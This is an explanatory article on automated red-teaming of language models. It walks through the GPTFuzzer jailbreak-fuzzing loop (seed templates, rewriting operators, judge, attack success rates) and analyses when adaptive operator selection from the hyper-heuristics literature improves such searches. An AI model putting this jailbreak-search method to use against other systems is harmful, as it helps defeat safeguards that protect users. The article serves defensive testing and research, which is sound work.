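# Choosing Attack Transformations in Automated Red-Teaming: What Research on Adaptive Operator Selection Shows

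## Red-teaming as a search over prompt transformations

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find inputs that make it misbehave, whether by giving a harmful answer or, when the model works as an agent with tools, by taking a harmful action. Developers use what they find to train the model against such attacks and to build filters around it.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) advises teams to agree on what counts as a violation before testing, and it treats refusing a legitimate request as a failure too. A shared definition also lets a team compare models. On the paper's 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, the leading open-weight model (one that anyone can download) produced a violation 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16%.

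At first people wrote most attacks by hand. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) argued in *GPTFUZZER* that this takes expertise and time, cannot keep up with the number of models and versions, and misses weaknesses that nobody thinks of. They also found that a known attack blocked by a ChatGPT update worked again once they added some text to its beginning. So a developer who trains against known attacks still has to test variants of them, which a machine can produce with little effort.

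By 2026 this kind of automation was routine. OpenAI built an in-house attacker, GPT-Red, to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), as reported in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's Anvil system uses Claude to look for attacks on the company's own models, according to *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026). The security firm Dreadnode described an agent that let one person run 674 attacks in about three hours.

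People still do some of the red-teaming. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes for new ways to attack leading models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, a researcher at Dreadnode, said in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that skilled humans still do better at long-horizon reasoning and at kinds of attack with little history. This is only his impression, since nobody had formally compared his agent with human experts.

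### One iteration of the search

Many automated attackers work by mutating an existing prompt and checking whether the change helped. The idea comes from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it random or semi-random inputs until something breaks. Yu and colleagues' GPTFuzzer is the clearest example. Its targets were 2023 models that are now long out of date, but its loop is still useful to learn from.

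The search starts from seeds, here 77 attack templates written by people. A template is a text with a gap where the search inserts a test question, one of 100 fixed harmful requests. One iteration runs as follows.

1. Pick a seed from the pool.
2. Pick an operator, meaning a transformation that turns one template into another, and apply it. A language model does the rewriting, with some randomness, so the same operator can turn the same seed into many different results.
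3. Insert the test questions into the new template and send each resulting prompt to the target, the model under test. Each prompt costs one query.
4. Pass each response to the judge, a classifier that marks it as a failure of the target or as a refusal.
5. Add the new template to the pool if it succeeded on at least one question. Otherwise discard it.

The loop repeats until the query budget runs out. GPTFuzzer has five operators. *Generate* writes a new template in the style of the old one but with different content, and *crossover* merges two templates. *Expand* adds material at the beginning of a template, *shorten* condenses it, and *rephrase* changes its wording while keeping the meaning.

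Yu and colleagues tested the parts of this design by changing one at a time and giving each version 50,000 queries. The target was Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta on which most of the human-written templates had failed. The table gives the share of the 100 questions on which the best single template succeeded, and the share on which at least one of the best five did.

| Version of GPTFuzzer | Best template | Best five |
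| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system (all five operators, tree-based seed choice) | 60% | 87% |
| Seeds picked at random | 37% | 55% |
| Seeds taken in rotation | 29% | 59% |
| Seeds picked by a standard bandit rule | 55% | 81% |
| *Crossover* only | 47% | 72% |
| *Expand* only | 39% | 65% |
| *Generate* only | 37% | 55% |
| *Rephrase* only | 32% | 59% |
| *Shorten* only | 23% | 49% |

A bandit rule (fourth row) repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards are unknown. It balances exploring the options against using the best one so far.

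These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. In *EasyJailbreak*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran GPTFuzzer inside their own framework, with different questions and a GPT-4 model as judge. They got 31% on the same Llama model and 0% on GPT-4. The order of the rows is probably more informative than the values.

### Three choices inside the loop

Each pass through the loop involves choosing a seed, choosing an operator and deciding what to keep. A designer who treats these as a single "strategy" will have trouble telling which of them produced a gain.

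The choice of seed templates can matter a great deal, even when the operators stay the same. Yu and colleagues took the 46 questions that no human-written template had broken on the Llama model and allowed up to 500 queries for each. Starting from the five strongest templates, the search broke all 46 questions, with an average of about 22 queries each. Starting from all 77 templates, it broke 43, with an average of about 178. Starting from only the templates that had failed on every question, it broke 21, with an average of about 359.

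Yu and colleagues compared using all five operators with using one, but did not compare rules for choosing among the five. In *TurboFuzzLLM*, Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept GPTFuzzer's loop and added a rule that learns during the search which operator works best on the descendants of each original template. When they switched back to random choice, the share of 200 test questions on which the attack succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 98% to 75%. This is only one comparison on one target, but it isolates the effect of how operators are chosen.

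The choice of what to keep determines what the operators will have to work on later. GPTFuzzer sets a low threshold for keeping a template, since one success out of 100 is enough. In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues attacked three models at once and kept only templates that succeeded on all three, because they wanted attacks that would transfer to other models. Zhou and colleagues' framework can also discard a rewritten prompt that has drifted off topic before querying the target model.

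### Where the theory of operator choice comes from

Optimisation researchers faced the problem of choosing operators decades before large language models existed. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes new ones by altering a candidate (mutation) or combining two (crossover), and retains the better ones. Its designer has to decide how often to use each of these operators. Smith and Fogarty's *Operator and Parameter Adaptation in Genetic Algorithms* reviews growing evidence that no single choice suits all problems and that the best choice changes during a run as the population becomes more alike.

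In the late 1980s, Davis proposed adjusting the operators' probabilities while the algorithm runs. *Adaptive Operator Selection with Dynamic Multi-Armed Bandits* (DaCosta, Fialho and colleagues, 2008) describes the method. An operator's probability rose when it helped produce a candidate better than the best in the population. A shrinking share of the credit also went to the operators that had produced the candidate's parents, since a mediocre candidate can have excellent offspring.

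DaCosta and colleagues call the general method adaptive operator selection and divide it into credit assignment, which scores each operator by the results of applying it, and a selection rule, which uses those scores to choose the next operator. The thesis *Adaptive Operator Selection for Optimization* adds that the method works online, using only the history of the current run. Sharma, López-Ibáñez and Kazakov (2020), in *Unified Framework for the Adaptive Operator Selection of Discrete Parameters*, later divided these two parts into five steps and estimated that recombining published versions of those steps would give more than 5,000 new methods.

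DaCosta and colleagues name two difficulties that any such method faces. First, it has to use some trials on operators that look poor, because their poor results may be due to chance, and this leaves fewer trials for the operator that looks best. Second, the best operator can change during the search, which makes old scores misleading.

A second line of work came to the same problem through factory scheduling and timetabling. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for finding good solutions. In 2000, researchers began to use "hyper-heuristic" for a heuristic that chooses heuristics. *Hyper-heuristics* (Burke, Gendreau and colleagues, 2013) traces the idea to 1963, when Fisher and Thompson studied rules for ordering jobs in a workshop. They found that a random mixture of the rules beat any single rule, and that learning was possible.

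GPTFuzzer shows the same pattern sixty years later. With the best template, all five operators together reached 60%, while the best single operator reached 47%. Neither this result nor the earlier one shows that learning beats a random mixture. A mixture is already a strong baseline, so a learned rule that only outperforms a single operator is weak evidence that learning helps.

In *A Classification of Hyper-heuristics Approaches*, Burke, Hyde and colleagues separate methods that select heuristics from methods that generate them. A selection hyper-heuristic picks from a given list. In GPTFuzzer, it would decide whether to shorten or rephrase next. A generation hyper-heuristic builds new heuristics out of components, so it might produce a sixth operator that the designer never wrote. The classification also includes methods that do not learn and pick from the list uniformly at random, which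 are the natural baseline for the others.

A selection hyper-heuristic usually has a second component, move acceptance, which decides whether the new solution replaces the old one. This corresponds to the last step of the red-teaming loop. *Recent advances in selection hyper-heuristics* (Drake, Kheiri and colleagues, 2019) also describes a convention called the domain barrier, under which the traditional hyper-heuristic receives only the number of heuristics, the value of each solution and whether to maximize or minimize that value. This lets people reuse the same code for vehicle routing and exam timetabling. Red-teamers have less reason to accept the restriction, and Goel and colleagues' rule breaks it by recording which original template each candidate descends from.

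### How prompt search differs from classical optimisation

Results from this older literature do not carry over automatically, first because they can rely on a very large number of fast evaluations. *Selection Hyper-heuristics Can Automatically Adjust the Learning Period* (Doerr, Oliveto and Warwicker, 2026) studies LeadingOnes, a test problem that scores a string of n bits by the number of ones at its start. Choosing randomly between two simple operators solves it in about 0.549n² evaluations on average, or roughly 549,000 for a string of 1,000 bits, which a computer can run very quickly.

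Every evaluation in a red-teaming search uses up part of a query budget, and an operator gets its score only after a whole batch of evaluations. With 50,000 queries and 100 questions per template, GPTFuzzer could test 500 new templates, about 100 for each operator. Goel and colleagues worked with 4,000 queries and 200 questions. A search that tested every template on every question would use up that budget after 20 templates, which is four trials per operator if there are five operators. No learning rule can learn much from four trials. Goel and colleagues therefore abandon a template early when it keeps failing, and this had the largest effect of all their changes.

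The second difference is that red-teaming relies on a judge, which usually returns yes or no for each response and is sometimes wrong. A classical objective function returns a number, usually the same one each time for the same input. A red-teaming search can get a finer score by counting successes over many questions, as GPTFuzzer does, but this requires more queries.

Rare successes make it harder to tell which operator works. Doerr and colleagues point out that in most discrete problems, an operator has a very low chance of improving anything in a single step. Simple hyper-heuristics that use only the result of the last step therefore do no better than random choice on the LeadingOnes benchmark. Observing each operator for longer solves this, but a small query budget does not allow it.

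The judge's errors can also mislead the search directly. Yu and colleagues trained their judge on hand-labelled responses. On held-out responses, it agreed with the human labels 96% of the time and wrongly flagged 2.71% of the harmless ones. If errors were independent and occurred at that rate, a template that drew no harmful answers to 100 questions would still have a 94% chance of at least one false success, which is enough to enter the pool. The true chance is probably lower, since flat refusals are easy to recognise. But when Zhou and colleagues tested the same classifier on 400 other labelled responses, its accuracy was only 90.5%.

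Tests on agents can sometimes avoid the problem. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a red-teaming agent whose judges check the simulated environment to see whether the attack achieved its goal. In contrast, Dreadnode's *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) presents a case study in which one language model served as both attacker and judge.

The third difference is that an optimiser can usually stop at one excellent solution, while a red team wants coverage, meaning the number of different kinds of failure, test questions or risk categories that its successful prompts span. A single excellent attack shows the developer only one weakness. When Goel and colleagues used GPTFuzzer in practice, they found that its templates often worked on the same questions and failed on the harder ones. An operator can earn a high score this way, by producing slight variations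 on a known success.

### The decisions in the order a builder meets them

A builder first has to decide whether the system should learn which operator to choose or pick one uniformly at random, which takes one line of code. Learning can do better only if the operators differ enough in yield and the budget allows enough trials to reveal the difference. Even small menus can produce many combinations. Dreadnode's agent had 68 goals, three types of attack and five transformation settings, which makes 1,020 combinations, so its 674 attacks left at least 346 untried. Before writing any code, the builder can compare the hoped-for gain with what learning has achieved in optimisation and software fuzzing.

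If learning still looks worthwhile, the next step is to decide what to reward. This comes before choosing the selection rule, because a good rule using a bad score will reach the wrong operator sooner. The remaining steps are to choose the rule and then test it against random choice with the same operators, seeds, judge and budget.

A search that passes this test may have passed by repeating one kind of success, so the builder next needs a way to keep the search broad. The last consideration is the operator set. Yu and colleagues converted multi-turn attacks into single messages for efficiency, and each of their five operators produces a template for a single message. However well it chooses among the five, a search built this way will not discover a failure that takes three turns to produce or one that starts in a tool's description.

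## Estimating whether learning can pay before building it

Learned choice can beat uniform random choice only if four conditions hold. The operators must differ in how often they succeed, since otherwise there is nothing to learn. Successes must be frequent enough to measure that difference. The best operator must stay best long enough for the search to use the measurement. And the budget must allow further attempts after the learning, because most of the gain comes then. A builder can roughly estimate all four before writing any code.

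LeadingOnes, a test problem that scores a string of bits by the number of ones at its start, is useful for studying how the conditions interact. It is simple enough that researchers can calculate how long each way of choosing operators takes and how much time a perfect learner would save, which nobody can do for a language model.

### Two operators whose order changes halfway

A string of n bits is scored by the number of consecutive ones at its start, so 11101011 scores 3. The search starts from a random string, applies an operator, and keeps the new string only if its score is higher. It repeats this until all n bits are ones, and its running time is the number of strings it has evaluated by then.

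Lissovoi, Oliveto and Warwicker (2018), in *Simple Hyper-heuristics Control the Neighbourhood Size of Randomised Local Search Optimally*, studied this search with two operators. One flips a single random bit, and the other flips two. If the current string starts with i ones, flipping any of them lowers the score, and flipping a bit after the first zero doesn't change it. So the score rises only if the operator flips the first zero and none of the ones before it.

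The one-bit operator has to hit one particular position out of n. Its success probability is therefore 1/n, however far the search has come.

The two-bit operator succeeds only if it flips the first zero and one of the n−i−1 bits after it. Of the n(n−1)/2 possible pairs of positions, n−i−1 meet this condition, so the success probability is 2(n−i−1)/(n(n−1)), or about 2(n−i)/n² for long strings.

When i is close to zero, the two-bit operator succeeds at a rate of about 2/n, twice the rate of the one-bit operator. Its rate falls steadily as the run of leading ones grows. The two rates are equal when 2(n−i)/n² = 1/n, or i = n/2. At i = 3n/4, the two-bit operator succeeds half as often as the one-bit operator. When the only zero left is at the end of the string, the two-bit operator cannot succeed, because its second flip always turns one of the leading ones into a zero.

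The running times follow from these rates. At each score, the average wait for an improvement is one divided by the success probability. The bits after the first zero are random, so an improvement often raises the score by more than one, and the search visits only about half of the possible scores. The expected total is therefore half the sum of the average waits over all scores from 0 to n−1. For the one-bit operator, the average wait is always n, which gives ½ × n × n = 0.5n². The table splits the totals at the halfway point and shows only the leading terms, rounded.

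| Way of choosing | First half | Second half | Total | For 1,000 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform random choice | 0.203n² | 0.347n² | 0.549n² | 549,000 |
| One-bit operator only | 0.250n² | 0.250n² | 0.500n² | 500,000 |
| Two-bit until halfway, then one-bit | 0.173n² | 0.250n² | 0.423n² | 423,000 |

The last row shows the best possible schedule of these two operators. It needs 23% fewer evaluations than random choice, so a learner on this problem can save at most 23%, and only if learning itself requires no extra evaluations.

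Random choice is slower than the one-bit operator over the whole run but about 19% faster in the first half, so it would look better if the search stopped halfway. Red-teaming searches usually stop because the budget has run out, so any estimate of how much a selection method helps should account for the length of the run.

### Why one trial teaches nothing

The obvious way to learn, called Random Gradient, is to keep using an operator while it works and switch when it fails. *Runtime analysis of selection hyper-heuristics with classical learning mechanisms* (Alanazi and Lehre, 2014) compared it with three rules that do not learn. One chooses operators uniformly at random, one applies them in a random order, and one tries them all and takes the best result. All four rules performed roughly the same. Lissovoi and colleagues later proved that on LeadingOnes all four take 0.549n² evaluations,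 apart from smaller terms.

Random Gradient does no better than the others because it almost always chooses its operator at random. With 1,000 bits, the two-bit operator fails 99.8% of the time at the start of the search and the one-bit operator fails 99.9% of the time, so a single failure gives almost no information about which is better. A success gives more, but the rule makes poor use of it, because the next trial almost certainly fails and the rule then goes back to choosing at random. The whole run contains at most 1,000 improvements, so the rule departs from random choice in at most 1,000 of its roughly 549,000 evaluations.

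Lissovoi and colleagues fixed the rule by giving each operator more time. Their version, Generalised Random Gradient, picks an operator at random and runs it for a fixed number of evaluations, called the learning period. If the operator improves the string within that period, the period restarts with the same operator. Otherwise, the rule picks again at random when the period ends.

The length of the learning period, τ, strongly affects how often the rule uses the better operator. An operator with success probability p stays in use for about (e^(pτ) − 1)/p evaluations. At the start of the search, the two operators' success probabilities are 2/n and 1/n. With a period of n/10, the better operator gets 51% of the evaluations, which is close to random choice. With a period of n it gets 65%, and with 5n almost 99%. The rule works without keeping scores because a good operator is less likely than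 a poorer one to go a whole period without a success.

Long periods can also waste time. Once the search passes the halfway point, the two-bit operator, if picked, stays in use until it has failed for a full period, so every wrong pick wastes at least one period. Lissovoi and colleagues proved that the rule reaches the ideal 0.423n² if the period grows faster than n but stays below about ½n ln n. For periods of 5n and 30n, their upper bounds are 0.465n² and 0.424n².

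Those results are for very long strings. In simulations with 10,000 bits, the rule beat the one-bit operator for all tested periods between 28,000 and 120,000 evaluations, long enough for the one-bit operator to succeed about 3 to 12 times on average. If the same range held for a red-teaming operator that succeeds on 10% of its tries, the search would have to try it roughly 30 to 120 times before dropping it. For an operator that succeeds on 1%, the range would be 300 to 1,200 tries. These figures are extrapolated from a very different problem, but they give a sense of the scale.

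The simulations also show how long a run must be before learning helps. Generalised Random Gradient beat the one-bit operator used alone only on strings of at least 200 bits. A run on a 200-bit string takes about 20,000 evaluations and contains about 100 improvements. Many red-teaming searches are shorter than this.

### Rewards and penalties

Many selection hyper-heuristics use a simple form of reinforcement learning. They keep a weight for each operator and choose operators in proportion to their weights. A success raises the operator's weight by a fixed reward, and a failure lowers it by a fixed penalty, within upper and lower limits.

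In *Limits to learning in reinforcement learning hyper-heuristics*, Alanazi and Lehre (2016) found that such rules perform about as well as uniform random choice whenever the chance of improving the solution stays below one half. Their experiments on bin packing and factory scheduling supported this finding. In *On the Runtime Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Hyper-Heuristics*, Oliveto, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that the result covers settings where the reward is no larger than the penalty. They also point out that the rule failed to find the best operator even though the test was easy, with only one operator able to improve the solution.

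Suppose the reward and the penalty are both 1. The weight of an operator with success probability p then changes by an average of p − (1 − p) per try, which is negative for any p below one half. An operator that succeeds 20% of the time loses an average of 0.6 per try, and one that succeeds 10% of the time loses 0.8. Both weights soon fall to the lower limit, so the search chooses between the two operators with equal probability, as it would without learning.

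Oliveto and colleagues showed that the same rule works if the reward is large enough to offset the failures that normally come between two successes. On LeadingOnes, the one-bit operator succeeds about once in n tries, so they set the penalty to 1/n and the reward to slightly more than 1. The one-bit operator's weight then rises very slowly on average. In the first half of the search, the two-bit operator succeeds more often, so its weight rises several times as fast.

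The upper limit on the weights also has to be chosen carefully. If it is too high, the two-bit operator builds up so much weight that the search keeps using it for too long after the halfway point. If it is too low, the one-bit operator eventually reaches the limit too, and the weights no longer distinguish the operators. Oliveto and colleagues proved that the rule reaches 0.423n² with a suitable limit. In their simulations, the best setting also slightly beat Generalised Random Gradient on all strings longer than 2,000 bits. On the longest, with nine billion bits, it averaged 0.425n², compared with 0.426n² for Generalised Random Gradient.

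The penalty has to match the operators' success rate. An operator with success rate p keeps a steady weight when the reward times p equals the penalty times (1 − p). If typical operators succeed 10% of the time, the penalty should be about one ninth of the reward, so that their weights stay level and a better operator's weight rises. Oliveto and colleagues could choose their values because they knew the success rates on LeadingOnes in advance, but a red team usually does not know them for a new target. If a rule tuned on a weak model, with a penalty of one ninth of the reward, were used on a stronger model where the operators succeed 1% or 2% of the time, it would push every weight to its minimum and choose at random without any visible error.

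### A learning period that adjusts itself

Generalised Random Gradient has the same difficulty, since someone has to choose its learning period. *How the Duration of the Learning Period Affects the Performance* (Lissovoi, Oliveto and Warwicker, 2020) used two other test functions to show how much the right choice depends on the problem.

On Ridge, the search can turn zeros into ones only from left to right, and the one-bit operator is always by far the best. The rule takes 2n² evaluations when the learning period is much shorter than n, because half of them use an operator that almost never succeeds, but only n² when the period is n ln n or more.

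On OneMax, the score is the number of ones anywhere in the string, so improvements are easy to find at first. Here a period of n or longer makes the search slower than using the one-bit operator alone, and the gap widens as the string grows. An operator that flips three bits at once will nearly always find an improvement within a period that long, even after it has become the worse choice, so the rule keeps it. The best fixed periods for OneMax are very short, below the order of log n.

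Doerr and colleagues removed the need to choose a period by letting it change during the run. An operator passes if it produces a set number of improvements, σ, before the period ends. If it passes, the same operator continues and the next period is slightly shorter. If it fails, the rule picks a new operator at random and lengthens the period by a larger factor. With σ = 4 and their recommended setting, a failure lengthens the period by about 11% and a pass shortens it by about 2.5%, so four passes cancel one failure. The period settles at a length where the current best operator passes most of the time and worse ones tend to fail.

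They proved that this rule also reaches the best possible time on LeadingOnes, and that the share of evaluations in which it uses the wrong operator approaches zero as the string grows. The period starts at a single evaluation and quickly reaches a suitable range. It lengthens through the first half, as the two-bit operator's successes become rarer, and then stays level. In simulations with three or more operators, every version they tested beat the best fixed periods. The builder still has to choose σ, but the results depend on it much less than on a fixed period.

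This is probably the most useful of the three designs for red-teaming, because success rates vary so much between targets. The builder does not have to guess the period, but the search still needs just as many successes. The shortest strings in these simulations had 1,000 bits, and runs on them took more than 400,000 evaluations.

### What a toy function cannot show

None of the constants above apply to prompts. The 23% saving comes from two particular operators whose rates cross at a known point, and another pair could save 2% or 80%.

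The proofs also leave out lower-order terms, which matter most in short runs, so a rule that is optimal on a billion-bit problem can do worse than random choice over 4,000 evaluations.

LeadingOnes also has exact scores, which a judge cannot give, and some step always improves the string, so the search never has to accept a worse one. *On the Time Complexity of Algorithm Selection Hyper-Heuristics for Multimodal Optimisation* (Lissovoi, Oliveto and Warwicker, 2019) describes benchmark functions of this kind as artificial constructions that isolate single difficulties. One of its functions, Cliff, has a false peak that a search can leave only by going downhill. With one-bit flips, a search that accepts only improvements gets stuck there at least half the time, and no amount of learning about operators would free it. If a rewrite likewise has to weaken an attack before a later one strengthens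 it, an operator's immediate success rate is a poor guide to its value.

The reasoning about evidence does carry over. A search has to record several successes from an operator before it can distinguish a good one from a poor one, and it has to do so before the ranking changes. Doerr and colleagues leave real-world problems to future work, and a proof about bit strings is not evidence that prompt operators differ enough to matter. A builder needs to estimate whether they do, using numbers from red-teaming.

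### A budget estimate for five operators

Suppose a search has five operators. One produces a successful prompt on 20% of its tries, and each of the other four does so on 10%. Each try sends one new prompt to the target once, so it uses one query.

Choosing operators uniformly at random succeeds on (20 + 4 × 10)/5 = 12% of tries. Always using the best operator would succeed on 20%. With these operators, learning can therefore produce at most 20/12, or about 1.67, times as many successes as random choice.

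The next question is how many tries it takes to tell 20% from 10%. The standard formula for comparing two success rates, p and q, gives the number of tries needed for each operator as about

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. A two-sided significance level of 5% means that two equal operators would appear different in 5% of experiments, and 80% power means that the test would detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time. For rates of 20% and 10%, the formula gives 196, so each operator needs about 200 tries, or 1,000 for all five. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

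| Best operator | Other four | Largest gain over random choice | Tries of each operator | Tries for all five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | 2.78 times | about 20 | 100 |
| 20% | 10% | 1.67 times | about 200 | 1,000 |
| 12% | 10% | 1.15 times | about 3,800 | 19,000 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 1.67 times | about 900 | 4,500 |
| 2% | 1% | 1.67 times | about 2,300 | 11,500 |

Large differences between the success rates of transformations take few tries to detect and are worth finding. A small difference, such as 12% against 10%, takes thousands of tries to detect and would improve the search by at most 15%.

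The last row should worry anyone testing a well-defended model. The ratio between the operators and the possible gain are the same as in the second row, but successes are ten times rarer. Telling just two of the operators apart takes about 4,600 tries, more than the 4,000 queries that Goel and colleagues allowed their search.

These figures are optimistic in assuming a perfect judge, and judge errors matter more when successes are rare. Yu and colleagues' judge wrongly flagged 2.71% of harmless responses. If that rate applied to every failed try, operators with true success rates of 2% and 1% would appear to succeed about 4.7% and 3.7% of the time. Distinguishing them would then take about 6,600 tries each instead of 2,300. The actual increase is probably smaller, since a judge should rarely mistake a flat refusal for a success.

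### A bandit can gain before it is certain

The table also overstates the difficulty because it relies on a significance test, which is designed to prove that two operators differ. A search only has to use the better operator more often than random selection would. If it favors the wrong one for a while, it does no worse than it would have done with one of the average operators.

A very simple learner shows how much this helps. It tries every operator the same number of times, then uses the one with the most successes for the rest of the budget. With success rates of 20% and 10%, it picks the right operator about 79% of the time after 50 tries of each, and about 99% of the time after 200. The next table shows the expected number of successes.

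| Budget in tries | Uniform random choice | 50 tries each, then commit | 200 tries each, then commit | Best operator known from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 120 | 165 | 120 | 200 |
| 2,000 | 240 | 344 | 319 | 400 |
| 4,000 | 480 | 703 | 717 | 800 |
| 10,000 | 1,200 | 1,780 | 1,911 | 2,000 |

With 1,000 tries, the careful learner uses all of them for testing and gains nothing over random choice, while the hasty one gets 37% more successes. A proper bandit rule should do better than either because it shifts its tries gradually as results come in and can recover from a bad start.

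At success rates of 2% and 1%, the advantage shrinks. After 200 tries of each operator, the crude learner picks the right one only about 56% of the time. Over 4,000 tries it would average around 59 successes, against 48 for random choice. But chance alone moves the count by about 7 in either direction, so a builder who ran each version once could easily see random choice do better.

The estimate also assumes that the same operator stays best for all 4,000 tries. If a different operator became best after 2,000 tries, a learner that used 1,000 tries for testing would have to test twice. It would end with about 640 successes instead of 717, even if it detected the change immediately. If the best operator changed every 1,000 tries, the learner would finish each test just as the result became outdated, and would do no better than random choice.

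The number of tries a budget allows also depends on what counts as a try. In GPTFuzzer each try uses 100 queries, so even its large budget allowed only half the tries needed to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 10% one. Each try gives a finer result than a single yes or no, which partly makes up for having fewer of them.

### Getting the numbers for a particular target

This estimate depends on the operators' success rates, which the builder does not have at the start. The easiest way to get them is to run the search with uniform random choice and record each operator's tries and successes. This requires no extra search, since the prompts it finds are useful anyway. Published results are only a rough substitute. Yu and colleagues' single-operator searches suggest that the operators differ, but the results are for whole searches, not single tries.

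A short pilot can mislead. If five operators all succeed 10% of the time and each is tried 100 times, on average the luckiest will have 13 or 14 successes and the unluckiest 6 or 7, so one will look twice as good as another even though all five are the same. The pilot should be long enough to rule this out, or the builder should run it again and check whether the same operator does best. If the gap disappears the second time, random choice is the better use of the budget.

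## Checking the expected gain against results in optimisation and software fuzzing

The budget estimate gives an upper limit on what learning can gain. Optimisation researchers have measured the actual gain on practical problems most directly by switching off learning in finished programs and rerunning them.

### Switching the learning off in route planners

The largest comparison of this kind concerns adaptive large neighbourhood search, which people use mostly to plan vehicle routes. The method improves a plan by repeatedly using one operator to remove some customers from the routes and another to put them back. It has several operators of each kind and picks among them at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights.

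After a set number of iterations, it updates each weight:

new weight = (1 − r) × old weight + r × (score ÷ number of uses).

The score reflects how well the operator did since the last update, and the reaction factor, r, controls how fast the weights respond to it. Setting r to 0 turns off the learning without changing anything else. The weights then stay fixed, and since they usually start out equal, the program picks its operators uniformly at random.

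Turkeš, Sörensen and colleagues, in *Meta-analysis of metaheuristics*, used this switch to pool results from many research groups. They found 134 studies, of which 63 met their criteria, and obtained results for 25 implementations. *Data for a meta-analysis of the adaptive layer* (Turkeš, Sörensen and colleagues, 2020) reports that, for most of the studies, the original researchers ran their own program with and without learning and sent in the results. The effect in each study was the average percentage by which learning improved the objective, such as total travel cost.

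The pooled effect is a weighted average of the studies' averages. Each study's weight is 1/(V + T²), where V is the uncertainty of that study's average and T² is the variance of the true effect between studies. Studies with many problem instances and consistent results get more weight, but adding T² keeps a few very precise studies from dominating.

On average, learning improved the objective by 0.14%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07% to 0.22%. The gain is probably real but very small. If all 25 implementations had equal weight, the width of the interval roughly implies that their effects had a standard deviation of about 0.19 percentage points, with most between −0.2% and 0.5%. Part of that spread is measurement noise.

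A single study can hardly detect an effect this small. For example, one study of full-truckload delivery planning compared versions of an algorithm with and without learning on three instances, with ten runs each. Learning made the plans 0.39% and 0.16% worse on two instances and 0.30% better on the third. The average improvement was −0.08%, with an interval from −0.48% to 0.32%.

Turkeš and colleagues concluded that learning adds considerable complexity and is worth using only in some very specific situations, although it did help in a few of the studies. I expect the 0.14% figure to be too low for a red-teaming search, for two reasons.

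The first is what it measures, which is the travel cost of the plan a route planner reaches after a long run, when both versions are close to the best plan they will find. Voigt, in *A review and ranking of operators in adaptive large neighborhood search*, notes that even inefficient operators are likely to find good solutions over 100,000 iterations, so the operators appear to differ less than they would over 100. A red-teaming search counts the failures it finds within a small budget, which is more like stopping the planner early. A 0.14% lower travel cost is also not comparable to 0.14% more successful prompts.

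The second is that the route planners' operators had usually been screened already. Voigt reviewed 211 articles and found that researchers often test their operators one by one and drop the harmful ones. When only good operators remain, a learner has little left to learn. A red-teamer with a dozen untested operators has more to gain, though dropping the worst after a pilot might achieve much of that gain. Voigt advises against relying on adaptive selection alone, since a search that starts with the wrong operators may do badly however it chooses among them.

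However, route planners can try each operator thousands of times with very little compute. If learning helps so little there, a search with only a few dozen tries per operator needs much larger differences between its operators to benefit from learning.

### The winner of the 2011 contest

Hyper-heuristic researchers share a benchmark, the Cross-domain Heuristic Search Challenge of 2011. Twenty programs competed on six kinds of problem, including bin packing, staff scheduling and vehicle routing. Each program ran 31 times on each of 30 instances, with ten minutes per run. The organisers supplied the operators and kept two of the six problems secret until the contest, so each program had to work with operators it had never used before.

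The winner, Adap-HH, learned in several ways at once. It rated every operator at the end of each phase of the search, used the better ones more often, and suspended or permanently dropped the poor ones. It also looked for pairs of operators that worked well in succession. *MuEvo* (2026) adds that Adap-HH chose operators with learning automata, rules that adjust each option's probability based on its results. Adap-HH also adapted its acceptance threshold and the strength of its operators, and could restart the search.

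Adriaensen, Ochoa and Nowé, in *A Benchmark Set Extension and Comparative Study for the HyFlex Framework*, compared the winner with two simple programs that pick operators uniformly at random. One accepts every new solution and the other rejects any that is worse than the current one. The winner has 4,477 lines of code, and the random programs have 21 and 27. The comparison covered 98 instances, 30 of them from three new problems. The table gives average results, scaled so that 0 is the best result any tested program reached on an instance and 1 is the worst.

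| Problems | Contest winner | Random choice, accepts everything | Random choice, rejects worse solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original six | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Bin packing (one of the six) | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| Knapsack (new) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Quadratic assignment (new) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Max-cut (new) | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.70 |

The winner was far better than either random program overall, and it came last on only one of the 98 instances. This consistency would matter to a team that tests many unfamiliar targets and cannot tune its search for each. Random choice matched or beat the winner on bin packing and max-cut, but only with the right acceptance rule, which differed between the two problems.

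The two random programs choose operators in the same way, so the large gaps between them come entirely from their acceptance rules. On quadratic assignment, changing the acceptance rule moved the average by 0.48, while the winner led the better random program by 0.05. The winner also had a better acceptance rule, so comparing it with either random program gives little evidence about learned selection.

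In *Case study*, Adriaensen and Nowé (2016) later examined the winner for unnecessary complexity. They removed the mechanisms it did not need, and the simplified program outperformed the original, according to *Key Principles in Cross-Domain Hyper-Heuristic Performance* (Sobotka, Kletzander and colleagues, 2025). The simplified program still selected its operators adaptively. Both results suggest adding mechanisms one at a time and keeping only those that improve the search.

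### Random choice with better operators

Sobotka and colleagues left the choice of operators random. Their simplest program picks a category of operator at random (local improvement, partial rebuilding or random change), then an operator within it. They made three changes to the operators it could use.

The first was the acceptance rule, under which an operator's result now counted only if it was not too much worse than the best solution so far. The permitted gap was a multiple of the average improvement seen during the run, and the multiple shrank from 5 to 1 as time ran out. Because the gap was scaled to the average improvement, the same rule could work on problems whose objective values have very different scales.

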